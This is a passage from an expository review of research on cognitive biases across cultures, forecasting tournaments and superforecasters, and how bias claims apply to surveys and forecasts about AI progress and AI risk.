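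In *Evolutionary Origins of the Endowment Effect*, Apicella, Azevedo and colleagues (2014) gave 91 Hadza adults a packet of biscuits, chosen at random from two kinds, and offered to swap it for the other kind. They then did the same with two lighters. The isolated Hadza swapped 53 percent of the time (95 percent interval 43 to 64), close to the half expected without an endowment effect, while those near Mangola swapped 25 percent of the time (16 to 34). The interval for the isolated group is consistent with a small endowment effect, but not with one as large as the other group's.

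The isolated Hadza behaved much like the dealers at List's sports card show, although the dealers had the most trading experience and the isolated Hadza had the least. The Hadza near Mangola behaved much like the ordinary collectors. Both results could be right if people with a little market experience learn to worry about a bad deal and later, with much more experience, learn that most swaps are safe. Neither study followed anyone through both stages.

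Selective migration is unlikely to explain the difference. For migration to explain it, nearly all the Hadza who were attached to their possessions would have had to move to Mangola, yet only 3.8 percent of social ties linked the exposed camps with two isolated camps across the lake. The cause is still uncertain because tourists brought trade, new goods and an example of how Westerners behave, and Apicella and colleagues say they cannot separate these influences. The exposed group also came from only three camps, so something else about that side of the lake could have contributed.

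Apicella and colleagues cite a 2010 study by Maddux and colleagues in which students of East Asian descent showed a weaker endowment effect than students of Western descent. Prompting participants to think of themselves as part of a group also weakened the effect. In these results the effect varied in size, whereas the findings from the isolated Hadza raise doubt about whether it appears at all.

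### Two kinds of overconfidence

Cultural differences in overconfidence depend on which kind researchers measure. One kind is rating oneself too highly. Henrich and colleagues report that 94 percent of American professors in one study considered themselves better than average. The tendency to overrate oneself is weaker in most non-Western samples, and in East Asia researchers often find that people don't overrate themselves or that they underrate themselves.

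J. Frank Yates and colleagues, who began comparing countries in the 1980s, found that Chinese participants were usually more overconfident than Americans when stating how likely their answers to general knowledge questions were to be correct, while Japanese participants were not. One explanation they explored is that people become too sure of an answer when they think of few reasons against it, which can happen even to people who don't have a high opinion of themselves.

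Even a real difference between national averages is little help in predicting one person's bias. Suppose the average Chinese participant is more overconfident than the average American by 0.3 standard deviations, and both groups vary equally. A randomly chosen Chinese participant would then be more overconfident than a randomly chosen American only about 58 percent of the time.

### How a test can create or hide a difference

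The same test can mean different things in different places, even when translated perfectly. One experiment in *Many Labs 2* asked people to mark where a rich or a poor person would live on a map of an imaginary city. Americans placed the rich person farther north (d = 1.03), while participants in Hong Kong placed the rich person farther south (d = −0.55). Hong Kong's wealth is concentrated in the south of the city, so both groups were using what they knew. A researcher who treated the American answer as correct would have recorded an error in Hong Kong.

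The language of the test also affects the result. *The Impact of Foreign Language on Meta-Reasoning in Moral Decisions* (2026) describes experiments by Keysar and colleagues in which the disease problem produced a smaller framing effect when people read it in a foreign language. Testing Chinese officials in English could therefore make them look less biased than they are at work. Apicella and colleagues tested both groups of Hadza in Swahili, which is not their first language. If the group near Mangola used Swahili more often, language could have contributed to the difference between the groups, though nobody has shown that language affects swapping.

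A study can miss a bias entirely if its prices don't suit the time and place. In Tversky and Kahneman's original framing problem, 68 percent of people would travel 20 minutes to save $5 on a $15 item, but only 29 percent would do so on a $125 item. *Revisiting mental accounting classic paradigms* (2025) repeated the problem with the same prices and got 11 and 7 percent, which is not a significant difference. Klein and colleagues had earlier raised the prices to suit 2014 and got 49 and 32 percent. The studies differed in other ways, but $5 now buys so little that hardly anyone will travel to save it, whatever the item costs. The same problem can arise in other countries if researchers convert dollars at the exchange rate and ignore local incomes.

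People in different countries may also use answer scales differently, which affects some measures more than others. Suppose everyone in one country adds 10 points to every percentage. A framing experiment will be unaffected, because the gap between the answers to the two wordings stays the same. But someone who is right 70 percent of the time and would otherwise say "70 percent" will say "80 percent" and look overconfident. Researchers can check for this by asking people to choose between a bet on their own answer and a lottery with a known chance of winning.

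Indirect measures are even harder to compare across countries. Some studies classify executives as overconfident if they hold stock options too long, and others use press descriptions of them. *Cognitive Biases and Moral-Regulatory Mechanisms in White-Collar Crime* (2026) warns that these measures depend on each country's pay practices and regulations. It urges researchers to check them against direct tests before comparing countries, especially in Latin America, Africa and the Middle East, where evidence is scarce.

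### Applying the evidence to China and other rarely sampled countries

For someone making a claim about a country with little evidence of its own, these starting assumptions seem reasonable:

| Bias | Will it appear? | Can one borrow the Western effect size? |
|---|---|---|
| Framing and other patterns in risky choice | Very likely | As a rough guide |
| Anchoring and base-rate neglect | Likely, since students in Nairobi showed both | With caution, because few comparisons exist |
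| Overconfident probabilities | Likely | No |
| Rating oneself too highly | Doubtful in East Asia | No |
| Endowment effect | Likely where people buy and sell every day | No |

An engineer in Shenzhen who has a degree, works with numbers and shops on her phone has more in common with the students in the large international studies than with an isolated Hadza forager. The lack of an endowment effect among isolated Hadza is therefore little reason to expect her to lack one. The international studies are a weaker guide to a senior official in Beijing, who is older than the students and has risen through a selection process that none of the participants were sampled from.

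Friedman's surveys covered officials from NATO allies and partners, and Yates's research did not test military officers, so neither provides direct evidence about Chinese officers. Both found overconfidence, however, so it is reasonable to expect Chinese officers to give overconfident probabilities when they answer quickly. Neither shows whether they would be more overconfident than American officers, or whether staff review would correct their forecasts. A difference between the two groups' forecasts would not by itself show which group is biased. The same is true of AI researchers from different regions, who disagree about when AI will reach certain milestones.

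Records of Chinese officials' decisions can help only if researchers can distinguish bias from obedience to a rule. In *The debiasing paradox*, Gao (2026) examines the reasoning in Chinese and American court rulings, including 217 Chinese cases about agreements that can require a company or its owners to buy back an investor's shares. Gao hypothesizes that guidance issued in 2019 to make Chinese rulings more consistent may act as an anchor. But a judge who follows official guidance may be doing her job rather than showing bias. A stronger test would be to give Chinese judges the same case in Chinese, with the same guidance, and vary only a number that they are legally required to ignore.

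## Checking evidence on trained forecasters

Most of the judges, officials and students in these studies had no training in avoiding biases, and nobody scored their judgments. Forecasting tournaments can train participants, and they score forecasts to show who does best. The winners should be the people most likely to have escaped the usual errors.

### From political experts to superforecasters

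The psychologist Philip Tetlock first studied professional experts. From 1987 to 2003, he collected their forecasts of political and economic events, mostly one to five years ahead, and he published the results in 2005 as *Expert Political Judgment*. Specialists struggled to outpredict experts from other fields on events in their own field, and to beat simple extrapolation from past rates of change. Kokotajlo (2019), in *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*, writes that many of the experts did worse than random chance. But the study did not show that experts in general were no better than dart-throwing chimpanzees, and *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024) rejects that popular summary.

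The experts who drew on many ideas and doubted their own foresight tended to forecast better than those who applied one big theory to everything. If some ways of thinking produce better forecasts, people may be able to learn them.

Tetlock could test this on a large scale because IARPA, a US intelligence research agency, ran a forecasting tournament from 2011 to 2015. US intelligence agencies had created IARPA as part of their response to having wrongly concluded that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction. Tetlock and Barbara Mellers entered a team called the Good Judgment Project. They recruited thousands of volunteers, who answered questions such as whether Serbia would become a candidate for European Union membership by the end of 2011. They randomly assigned volunteers to receive training or not, and to work alone or in teams.

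After each year, the researchers named the most accurate 2 percent of forecasters "superforecasters" and put them together in elite teams. The researchers chose this cut-off, which was not a natural boundary. Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2016) notes that Tetlock just took the top sixty forecasters and called them superforecasters.

### How the tournament scored forecasts

Suppose a forecaster gives Syria's president, Bashar al-Assad, a 60 percent chance of still being in office at the end of 2016. Her Brier score is (1 − 0.6)² = 0.16 if he stays and (0 − 0.6)² = 0.36 if he goes. *Improving the accuracy of geopolitical risk assessments* uses this example, but the tournament used an older version of the score that adds up the squared errors for every possible answer. On a yes-or-no question this doubles the result, to 0.32 or 0.72, and someone who always answers "50 percent" scores 0.5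 instead of 0.25.

The project also averaged the score over every day a question was open. If the forecaster says 60 percent for 50 days and 90 percent for the next 50, and Assad stays, she scores (0.32 + 0.02)/2 = 0.17 on the older scale. Raising her estimate sooner would have improved her score, so the tournament rewarded people who followed the news and updated often.

Forecasting studies can use different scoring scales, so their scores aren't always directly comparable. The best superforecaster in the tournament's second year scored 0.14, which is about 0.07 on the scale used for the Canadian intelligence analysts, who scored 0.074 (lower is better). These similar scores don't show equal skill, because the analysts wrote their own questions, while the tournament tried to avoid questions with obvious answers.

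The project's official forecasts were also more accurate than those of a typical member. According to Tetlock (2015), in *A Short Course in Superforecasting, Class II*, IARPA hoped for forecasts 20 percent better than the average of an independent crowd in the first year and 30 percent better in the second. The project beat the crowd by 60 and 78 percent. It combined many people's forecasts, gave more weight to those with good records and made the result more extreme, so these figures measure the accuracy of the combined forecast rather than that of any one volunteer.

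### Superforecasters in the laboratory

Someone can predict elections well and still neglect base rates on paper. To see whether the skills go together, Mellers and colleagues gave laboratory tasks to superforecasters, regular forecasters from the same tournament and undergraduates with no forecasting experience. One survey included the mammography problem and four others that call for Bayes' rule:

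| Problem | Right answer | Superforecasters correct | Regular forecasters correct | Undergraduates correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does a woman with a positive mammogram have cancer? | 7.8% | 40% | 18% | 11% |
| Is an engine part that fails a screening test really cracked? | 47% | 46% | 19% | 6% |
| Did a black ball come from the less likely of two urns? | 29% | 34% | 13% | 5% |
| Did a plain cookie come from the jar with more plain cookies? | 60% | 55% | 28% | 28% |
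| Does a person with a positive test have HIV? | 20% | 78% | 49% | 44% |

Answers within 1 percentage point of the correct one counted as correct. Superforecasters did significantly better on every problem, but only 67 of them took this survey, so the size of their lead is uncertain. On the mammography problem, they beat regular forecasters by 22 percentage points, with a 95 percent interval of about 8 to 36.

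Most superforecasters got that problem wrong, and their wrong answers were off by an average of 44 percentage points. Regular forecasters who got it wrong were off by 52 points and undergraduates by 47, and neither group differed significantly from the superforecasters. Results on the other problems were much the same. Superforecasters were more likely than the other groups to know or work out the method, but those who didn't had no better intuition than the others.

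Wording also made a large difference. Undergraduates did slightly better on the HIV problem, which gave counts of people, than superforecasters did on the mammography problem, although the HIV problem also had simpler arithmetic.

An earlier survey, which 173 superforecasters completed, tested how people choose evidence. In one task, a patient had an 80 percent chance of one disease and a 20 percent chance of another, and participants chose between two tests. The first was likely to come back positive for the more probable disease. The second distinguished the diseases better, and would have led to the right treatment 90 percent of the time instead of 88. Preferring the first test shows congruence bias, the tendency to look for results that agree with a favored explanation. Superforecasters avoided it 77 percent of the time, regular forecasters 63 percent and undergraduates 54 percent.

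In another task, participants could choose a test whose result could not change the treatment. Superforecasters declined the test 71 percent of the time, regular forecasters 63 percent and undergraduates 38 percent. In a third task, where participants chose which two facts to look up, the three groups did not differ significantly.

These results are good evidence that superforecasters are less biased than the other groups on several tasks, but they don't show why. The regular forecasters had worked alone and without training, so superforecasters may have learned some of these skills during the project. People interested in judgment may also have seen the mammography problem before.

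### Three months or six

The scope test checks whether forecasters neglect the length of the period they are asked about. In early 2012, researchers asked some forecasters how likely Assad's government was to fall within three months and asked others about six months. The probability for six months must be at least as high, but people may instead judge how weak the government seems and give the same answer for either period. In Edge's *A Short Course in Superforecasting, Class V* (2015), Tetlock compares this with Kahneman's experiments on how people value different numbers of ducks and lakes.

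Regular forecasters gave a 40 percent chance for three months and 41 percent for six. Superforecasters gave 15 and 24 percent.

If the risk stayed constant, a 15 percent chance over three months would imply 1 − 0.85² ≈ 28 percent over six, which is close to the superforecasters' answer. The regular forecasters' 40 percent would imply 64 percent. Their two answers are consistent only if a government that survived the first three months had less than a 2 percent chance of falling in the next three. The risk could change over time, but it is hard to see why it would drop so sharply. Regular forecasters responded more to the time frame on other questions, though still not enough.

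### An hour of training

Superforecasters were a selected group, so the volunteers who were randomly assigned to training provide better evidence that people can learn to forecast. *Developing expert political judgment* (Chang, Chen and colleagues, 2016) describes lessons, each taking less than an hour, that taught people to begin with a comparison class (a set of similar cases), average several estimates, use statistical models and watch for common biases.

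Iraq shows how a comparison class works. Chang and colleagues count 3 of the 18 countries in the Middle East, or 17 percent, as having nuclear, chemical or biological weapons at the time of the 2003 invasion. That was only a starting point, since Iraq had used chemical weapons in the 1980s. But analysts who began at 17 percent would have needed strong evidence to become nearly certain that Iraq had such weapons.

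Trained forecasters had better Brier scores than untrained ones in all four years. Chang and colleagues report a gain of 6 to 11 percent, though their figure for the second year is 12 percent. Trained forecasters did better both early and late in each season, which lasted about nine months. This is stronger evidence of a lasting effect than the officials' two-minute training could provide.

It is less clear which part of the lesson helped. In the first year, some volunteers instead learned to imagine best and worst cases and to question their assumptions, and they improved as much. Trained forecasters also updated their forecasts more often. In the third year, they made 4.3 forecasts per question, compared with 1.9 for untrained forecasters, so some of the gain may have come from extra work.

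Forecasts that people explained with a comparison class were more accurate than other forecasts. Kokotajlo wonders whether questions with an obvious comparison class are easier. Chang and colleagues adjusted scores for the difficulty of each question, which answers much of this objection. But forecasters who choose to use comparison classes may be better in other ways.

The analysis also left out anyone who attempted 30 questions or fewer in a year. If the lesson affected who kept answering questions, the two groups were no longer quite comparable.

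### Less bias or less noise

The lesson warned people about biases, but Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues (2021) found in *Bias, Information, Noise* that most of the gain came from reducing noise, or random error.

They explain the difference between bias, noise and information with a game in which people state the chance that two tosses of a fair coin will both come up heads. For someone who has seen neither toss, the right answer is 25 percent. Someone who thinks the coin lands heads 60 percent of the time shows bias, because he will say 36 percent every time, which is too high. Someone who mistakes an unrelated toss for the first of the two shows noise. He will say 50 percent after heads and 0 after tails, so his answers average 25 percent but vary with a toss that has no bearing on the result. A person who sees the actual first toss will also say 50 percent or 0, but her answers vary because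 she has information.

Satopää and colleagues used a statistical model to estimate how much each part contributed to accuracy 30 days before a question resolved:

| Comparison | Less noise | Less bias | More information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained and untrained individuals | 6.2% | 0.8% | 0.0% |
| Trained teams and trained individuals | 8.1% | 6.0% | 3.8% |
| Superforecasters and trained teams | 16.9% | 10.0% | 6.4% |
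| Superforecasters and untrained individuals | 23.5% | 15.0% | 8.1% |

Each figure is the improvement in Brier score as a share of the less accurate group's score. Noise reduction accounts for nearly nine-tenths of the gain from training individuals, but only about half of the superforecasters' advantage.

In this model, "bias" means only a general tendency to overestimate or underestimate the chance that the status quo will change. Overconfidence counts as noise, because random error pushes forecasts too far toward 0 and 100 percent. So the result doesn't mean that training failed to reduce biases in the usual sense. Chang and colleagues cite other analyses of the same tournament in which training did reduce overconfidence. The training seems to have made forecasts steadier and less extreme but done little to reduce the volunteers' tendency to expect too much change.

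The distinction matters when choosing a remedy. Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues found in *Decomposing the Effects of Crowd-Wisdom Aggregators* that simply averaging people's forecasts works almost entirely by reducing noise. Averaging therefore doesn't correct an error that everyone shares, such as expecting too much change.

### Selection, training, teamwork and motivation

Adding up the rows of the table gives a gain of 7 percent from training, 18 percent from teamwork and 33 percent from moving from an ordinary trained team to the superforecasters. The researchers assigned training and teamwork at random, so those two gains are probably real effects. The largest gain is not supported by random assignment, because superforecasters earned their places by forecasting well.

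Some of that gain must come from lasting differences between people. If top scores were pure luck, about 2 percent of superforecasters would have stayed in the top 2 percent the following year. Kokotajlo reports that roughly 70 percent did. But they spent that year in elite teams, whose members were more likely to share relevant news and question one another, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Superforecasters*. Mellers, Stone and colleagues (2015) conclude in *Identifying and Cultivating Superforecasters as a Method of Improving Probabilistic Predictions* that the project partly discovered and partly created its superforecasters. To separate the two effects, the researchers could have left a random half of the top performers in ordinary teams.

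Teamwork reduced bias as well as noise, whereas discussion did not reduce the hawkish biases that Kertzer and colleagues studied. The two studies examined different biases, but they also used different kinds of groups. The project warned its teams about groupthink and told them to challenge one another, and members who made extreme forecasts that proved wrong could lose standing with their teammates. There is little reason to expect the same benefit in a committee that receives no such instructions and never learns its score.

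Motivation is the hardest explanation to test, because nobody can assign it at random and all the forecasters were volunteers. In Inverse's *The Ability to Predict the Future Is Just Another Skill*, Tetlock said that intrinsic motivation explained why the forecasters predicted better than intelligence analysts. However, *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts* disputes the common claim that superforecasters beat analysts by 30 percent. That figure comes from comparing a prediction market for analysts with the project's best method of combining forecasts. When both groups used prediction markets, they did about equally well, so there may be little difference in accuracy for motivation to explain.

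Within the project, cognitive ability and the number of forecasts a person made per question reliably predicted accuracy, while questionnaire scores for grit and open-mindedness did not. Motivation may still matter, since people who keep updating their forecasts are presumably motivated.

Wanting to win can also make forecasts worse. About ten days before questions resolved, superforecasters briefly became more biased than ordinary teams because they underestimated the chance of late changes. Satopää and colleagues suspect that some were trying to finish first. A forecaster who believes an event has a 5 percent chance can report 0.5 percent instead. This worsens her expected score, but if the event doesn't happen, as is likely, she scores slightly better and has a better chance of finishing first.

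### From months to decades

Most of the tournament's questions resolved within a year, and Satopää and colleagues used only those open for 180 days or less. In a passage Kokotajlo quotes, Tetlock wrote that his experts' accuracy fell toward chance five years out and that nobody has shown skill at predicting anything beyond the obvious ten years ahead. But his 2005 study presented no results for forecasts longer than five years, so it could not show that accurate forecasts at that range are impossible.

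Old predictions rarely help settle the question. In *How feasible is long range forecasting*, Luke Muehlhauser reviewed forecasts made at least ten years ahead and found that many were too vague to score and few gave probabilities.

Tetlock and colleagues' 2024 article is a rare direct test of long-range forecasting. In 1988 and 1997, the researchers asked specialists and generalists which countries would acquire nuclear weapons within 5, 10 and 25 years, and in 1997 they also asked about changes to national borders. Specialists did better than generalists on nuclear weapons but had no advantage on borders, even in the short run. Accuracy also fell faster over time on borders than on nuclear weapons.

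Some long-range skill therefore seems possible, but the evidence is limited. Tetlock and colleagues deliberately chose subjects that change slowly, and they acknowledge small samples, crude measures of expertise and forecasters who had little time to think. The result also depends on a few events. If Iran had acquired a nuclear weapon before 2022, the specialists' lead would have been larger, and a nuclear war would have eliminated it. The study doesn't show how far ahead superforecasters can predict, because the participants were not superforecasters.

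Some of superforecasters' skills should still help with forecasts over decades. Comparison classes don't depend on this week's news, and attention to time frames matters more as the period grows. Tetlock and colleagues give the example of a 1 percent yearly risk of nuclear war. If the years are independent, the risk over a century is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63 percent. Adding the yearly risks gives 100 percent, and ignoring the time frame gives 1 percent.

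Frequent updating helps much less when someone has to decide now based on a 25-year forecast. Identifying the best forecasters is also harder. The Good Judgment Project could do so after a year because each forecaster had answered dozens of questions with known outcomes. Choosing the top 2 percent of 25-year forecasters the same way would take 25 years, and many of them would have retired by then.

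## Judging claims about AI researchers, policymakers and AI risk forecasters

Claims about bias are common in arguments over advanced AI. Critics attribute high estimates of its danger to anchoring on other people's numbers, and low estimates to a failure to imagine change. Most of these estimates look decades ahead, and nobody has a long record of accurate forecasts over that span. But researchers have tested some of the claims about bias directly on AI experts and forecasters.

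### When AI researchers expect machines to outperform people

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports an October 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI journals and conferences. Many of them estimated when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. A randomly chosen half gave the number of years until the probability of this reached 10, 50 and 90 percent. The other half gave the probability that it would happen within fixed periods, usually 10, 20 and 50 years. The estimated probability reached 50 percent after 17 years in the first group and after 34 years in the second.

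People who see an even chance within 17 years should see a better than even chance within 20. But the group asked about fixed periods reached an even chance only at 34 years. Because Grace and colleagues assigned the formats at random, this is good evidence of a framing effect in experts judging their own field. It doesn't show which format produces more accurate answers.

The effect is large enough to create a false trend. If one survey used fixed periods and the next used fixed probabilities, the expected date would move 17 years closer even if nobody had changed their mind. Grace and colleagues avoided this by using both formats in each survey. Their combined forecast moved from 2060 in the 2022 survey to 2047 in the 2023 survey. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025), a survey of AI researchers and the public, also used both formats.

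A larger gap is weaker evidence of framing. The researchers put an even chance of machines being able to take over every occupation at 2116, about 70 years later than for every task. This is odd, since an occupation seems to consist of tasks. Grace and colleagues say the gap would be a framing effect if both questions describe the same event, but they give reasons why it may not be only that:

- Respondents may not see tasks and occupations as so closely connected.
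- Only the question about tasks told them to assume that science would continue without major disruption.
- Before the question about all occupations, respondents had to consider four particular jobs and name one that would be among the last to go.

Naming the job hardest to automate could itself make full automation seem further off. But the questions differed in several ways, so nobody can say how much each difference contributed.

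In the 2016, 2022 and 2023 surveys, researchers with undergraduate degrees from Asia predicted a significantly earlier date for machines outperforming people at every task than researchers with degrees from North America did. At least one group must be wrong about the date, but it need not be biased, because the two groups may work on different problems or know different things about the industry.

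The dates are now outdated because the researchers gave them before three years of rapid progress. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) examines whether researchers gave earlier dates in 2023 because they had really updated their views or because of an old habit of placing human-level AI 15 to 25 years in the future. The combined forecast of 24 years in 2023 fits the habit, but the forecasts of 37 years in 2022 and 45 years in 2016 are too long to fit it.

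Grace and colleagues also asked researchers one of two questions about extinction. Some estimated the chance that AI advances would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power. Others estimated the chance that this would happen because humans could not control advanced AI. The second event is one way for the first to happen, so it can't be more likely. Yet 51 percent of those asked about the second event gave it at least a 10 percent chance, compared with 47 percent of those asked about the first. The 4-point difference could be due to chance, though if the researchers were consistent, we would expect a difference in the opposite direction.

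The median answers to the extinction questions were all 5 or 10 percent. Every version asked for a probability, so this apparent stability doesn't show what the researchers would have answered if asked for odds.

### Percentages, odds and the risk of extinction

In a survey of the public that accompanied the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, answers given as percentages differed enormously from answers given as odds. The tournament ran from June to October 2022, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*. Bridget Williams, who wrote up some of the results with the institute, counts 89 superforecasters and 80 experts as participants. They estimated the risks from AI, nuclear weapons and disease, explained their reasons, and tried to persuade one another.

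The public survey covered college graduates, mostly from the UK and the US. When the institute asked for the chance of human extinction by 2100 as a percentage, the median answer was 5 percent. When it asked for odds in the form "1 in X" and gave examples of rare events, such as being struck by lightning, the median was 1 in 15 million. The first answer is 750,000 times the second. Most respondents probably had no settled estimate and relied on the question's format and examples to choose one.

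The second version changed the format and also added examples, so the survey can't separate their effects. The examples may have lowered the answers. People may also associate odds with lotteries and percentages with elections, as one commenter on the announcement suggested.

An institute employee, replying in a personal capacity, thought the format had probably affected the tournament's participants less, because the experts mostly held views on these risks already and superforecasters are more fluent in probability. This is plausible, but the employee did not test it. Most superforecasters got the mammography problem wrong, so their fluency has limits. A smaller effect could also matter a great deal. The median superforecaster gave extinction from any cause a 1 percent chance, and a format effect of only a thousandfold would turn that into 1 in 100,000.

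### Why the two sides did not agree

The median expert in the tournament put the chance of extinction by 2100 at 6 percent, six times the superforecasters' figure. The gap was widest on AI. Grace and colleagues report that the median estimate of the chance of extinction caused by AI was 3 percent among AI experts and 0.38 percent among superforecasters.

Part of the gap may come from who took part. About 42 percent of the experts and 9 percent of the superforecasters had attended a meetup for effective altruism, a movement in which many people worry about AI. Fifty-one percent of the experts dropped out, compared with 19 percent of the superforecasters. If the experts who stayed were unusually worried, their median would overstate the concern of AI experts in general, even if they all reasoned perfectly. But some people may attend these meetups because they have studied the risk and found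 it serious.

Months of discussion changed few minds, even though participants could earn money for persuading others. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, suggest that participants may have been looking for evidence that confirmed their views, since they faced no embarrassment from having a forecast for 2100 scored. As evidence, they report that the strongest believers in AI risk made especially extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run. These participants also overestimated how much risk others saw.

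Stubbornness alone would not be proof of bias. To move from 0.38 to 3 percent, a superforecaster would need evidence about eight times as likely in a world heading for extinction by AI as in one that is not:

(0.03/0.97) ÷ (0.0038/0.9962) ≈ 8.1

Few arguments in an online discussion are that strong. Participants also blamed the debate's format of written comments. One recalled forgetting the subject while waiting more than a week for replies.

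### What the first resolved questions showed

By 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that both groups had underestimated AI. The table gives the probabilities they had assigned to what happened on three tests of language models and at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students:

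| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (questions from many academic subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The four outcomes were not independent, because better language models improve results on all of them. If they had been independent, the chance of all four happening would have been about 1 in 32,000 by the superforecasters' figures and about 1 in 500 by the experts'. If all four depended on a single development, the chance could be as high as 2.3 percent for the superforecasters and 8.6 percent for the experts. As evidence of poor calibration, four misses with a common cause are closer to one miss than to four, and even a well-calibrated forecaster will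 sometimes miss.

Forecasts on the other questions are evidence against a general tendency to underrate new technology, because both groups overestimated progress in climate technology. The median superforecaster predicted that machines would capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and the median expert predicted 0.60 million, but the actual figure was 0.01 million.

Across all resolved questions, superforecasters and experts in their own fields were about equally accurate. Individual forecasters did no better than a simple rule of predicting no change or a continuation of the current trend, but taking the median of many forecasts improved accuracy considerably.

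The institute had hoped to use short-run accuracy to judge whose long-run views deserved more trust, but it found correlations close to zero between participants' accuracy and their estimates of the risks by 2100. With at most 169 people, the study could easily have missed a true correlation of 0.1. Still, the results give no good reason to prefer the superforecasters' estimate of 0.38 percent or the experts' 3 percent. The experts' better forecasts of AI progress are relevant to how soon powerful systems will arrive, but a person can expect such systems early and still think them safe.

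### A panel that answers again and again

The Forecasting Research Institute now also runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which questions the same people repeatedly. According to the institute's *Introducing LEAP*, the panel includes computer scientists, economists, people who work in AI companies or on AI policy, 60 superforecasters, and 1,400 members of the public. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, attribute about half of the variation in experts' forecasts to each expert's own uncertainty and half to disagreement between experts.

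In 2025, the panel estimated the chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics by 2040. The median expert said 60 percent. A quarter of the experts said at least 81 percent, and another quarter said at most 30 percent. If AI does this by 2040, the result will favor a forecast of 81 percent over one of 30 percent by 2.7 to 1. It won't show that the expert who said 30 percent was biased, because events with a 30 percent chance happen three times in ten.

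Readers can also attribute to survey participants a belief they never stated. LEAP described slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for AI progress by 2030, and asked experts what percentage of the panel would later say each one best matched what had happened. The average expert answered 23 percent for the rapid scenario. The institute first reported this as a 23 percent chance of rapid progress, and corrected the wording after critics objected.

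The objection matters because experts with very different beliefs can both answer 23 percent. One may be certain that progress will be moderate, but expect 23 percent of the panel to call it rapid. Another may see a 23 percent chance of progress so fast that everyone calls it rapid, and otherwise expect nobody to. Critics also complained that even the slow scenario assumed a lot of progress, which might make faster scenarios seem more normal. The institute replied that respondents only had to choose the best match. Nobody knows whether the ambitious slow scenario affected the answers, because there was no version with a less ambitious one to compare.

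### The 2026 forecasts so far

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) gives the panel's forecasts for artificial general intelligence. It defines this as a commercial system that outperforms 90th-percentile professionals at nearly all tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost. The median expert gave an 80 percent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. If that happened, the median expert expected it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047.

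The condition is easy to overlook. Multiplying the experts' two medians gives 0.8 × 0.5 = 40 percent by 2050, not 50 percent. A straight line between the dates they gave would put the 50 percent point around 2057. Someone who quotes "2050" as the experts' midpoint therefore places it several years too early, even if nobody's judgment is biased.

Forecasts of AI systems' time horizons at the end of 2026 began to look wrong sooner. The time horizon is a measure developed by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that researchers estimate how long each software task takes a human expert, then fit a curve relating that time to an AI system's chance of success. An 80 percent time horizon of three hours means that the system succeeds 80 percent of the time at tasks that take an expert three hours.

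The best system had a time horizon of 1.5 hours when the survey opened on April 20, and the median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On May 8, before the survey had closed, METR reported 3 hours and 6 minutes for a new model, only about 18 minutes short of the median forecast with more than seven months left in the year.

Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, describes a similar miss. In January she predicted that the 50 percent time horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of 2026. By early March, METR's estimate for a new model was already about 12 hours, up from about 5, and she concluded that her forecast was much too conservative. But it is hard to find the fault in her method. She had extended the long-run trend and then raised the result in case progress had sped up, which was the right direction to adjust.

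The 12-hour estimate was also very uncertain, with a 95 percent interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR had few long tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's November update, reports that capabilities are getting harder to measure. Forecasters who want to learn from their mistakes therefore get feedback that is quick but not very clear.

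Other forecasts missed in different directions. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* found that the combined forecast in a 2025 exercise was about right on benchmarks, too low on revenue and too high on public attention to AI. Superforecasters have also raised their expectations since 2025. On LEAP's ten-level scale of AI's expected impact by 2040, their average rose by 0.39 between the first survey and the eighth, while the experts' rose by 0.20. An upward revision makes sense for people who had underestimated progress, but these figures can't show whether they have revised enough.

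### Programmers who misjudged their own speed

People can misjudge AI even while they are using it. In a 2025 trial, METR gave 16 experienced programmers 246 tasks on software projects they knew well, and decided at random whether they could use AI on each task. The programmers expected AI to reduce their working time by 24 percent. Afterwards, they believed the reduction had been 20 percent. The tasks actually took 19 percent longer with AI.

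This is better evidence of bias than a missed forecast, because the programmers were wrong on average about something that had already happened. They knew when they had finished each task but never saw how long it would have taken without AI. Traders who check prices too often have the same problem. But 16 people are a small sample, and the trial can't show whether programmers elsewhere made the same mistake.

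The slowdown itself is out of date as a guide to current tools. According to a reader's comment on the AI Futures Project's blog, METR found its later study too confounded to measure the effect cleanly, but the participants' behavior and interviews suggested that AI was saving them more time in early 2026 than a year before. The interviews are weak evidence of this, because the first group had been so wrong about its own speed.

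### Policymakers

LEAP includes 119 people who work on AI policy, but they are not the officials who make the decisions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025) reports that the policy group in the second survey consisted of research staff at think tanks. Their forecasts resembled those of the other experts. When the institute compared computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy experts in pairs, only 32 of 408 differences were statistically significant, and about 20 would be expected by chance. This counts against the idea that people in policy are unusually ignorant or afraid of AI. It is weak evidence about bias, because all four groups could share the same bias.

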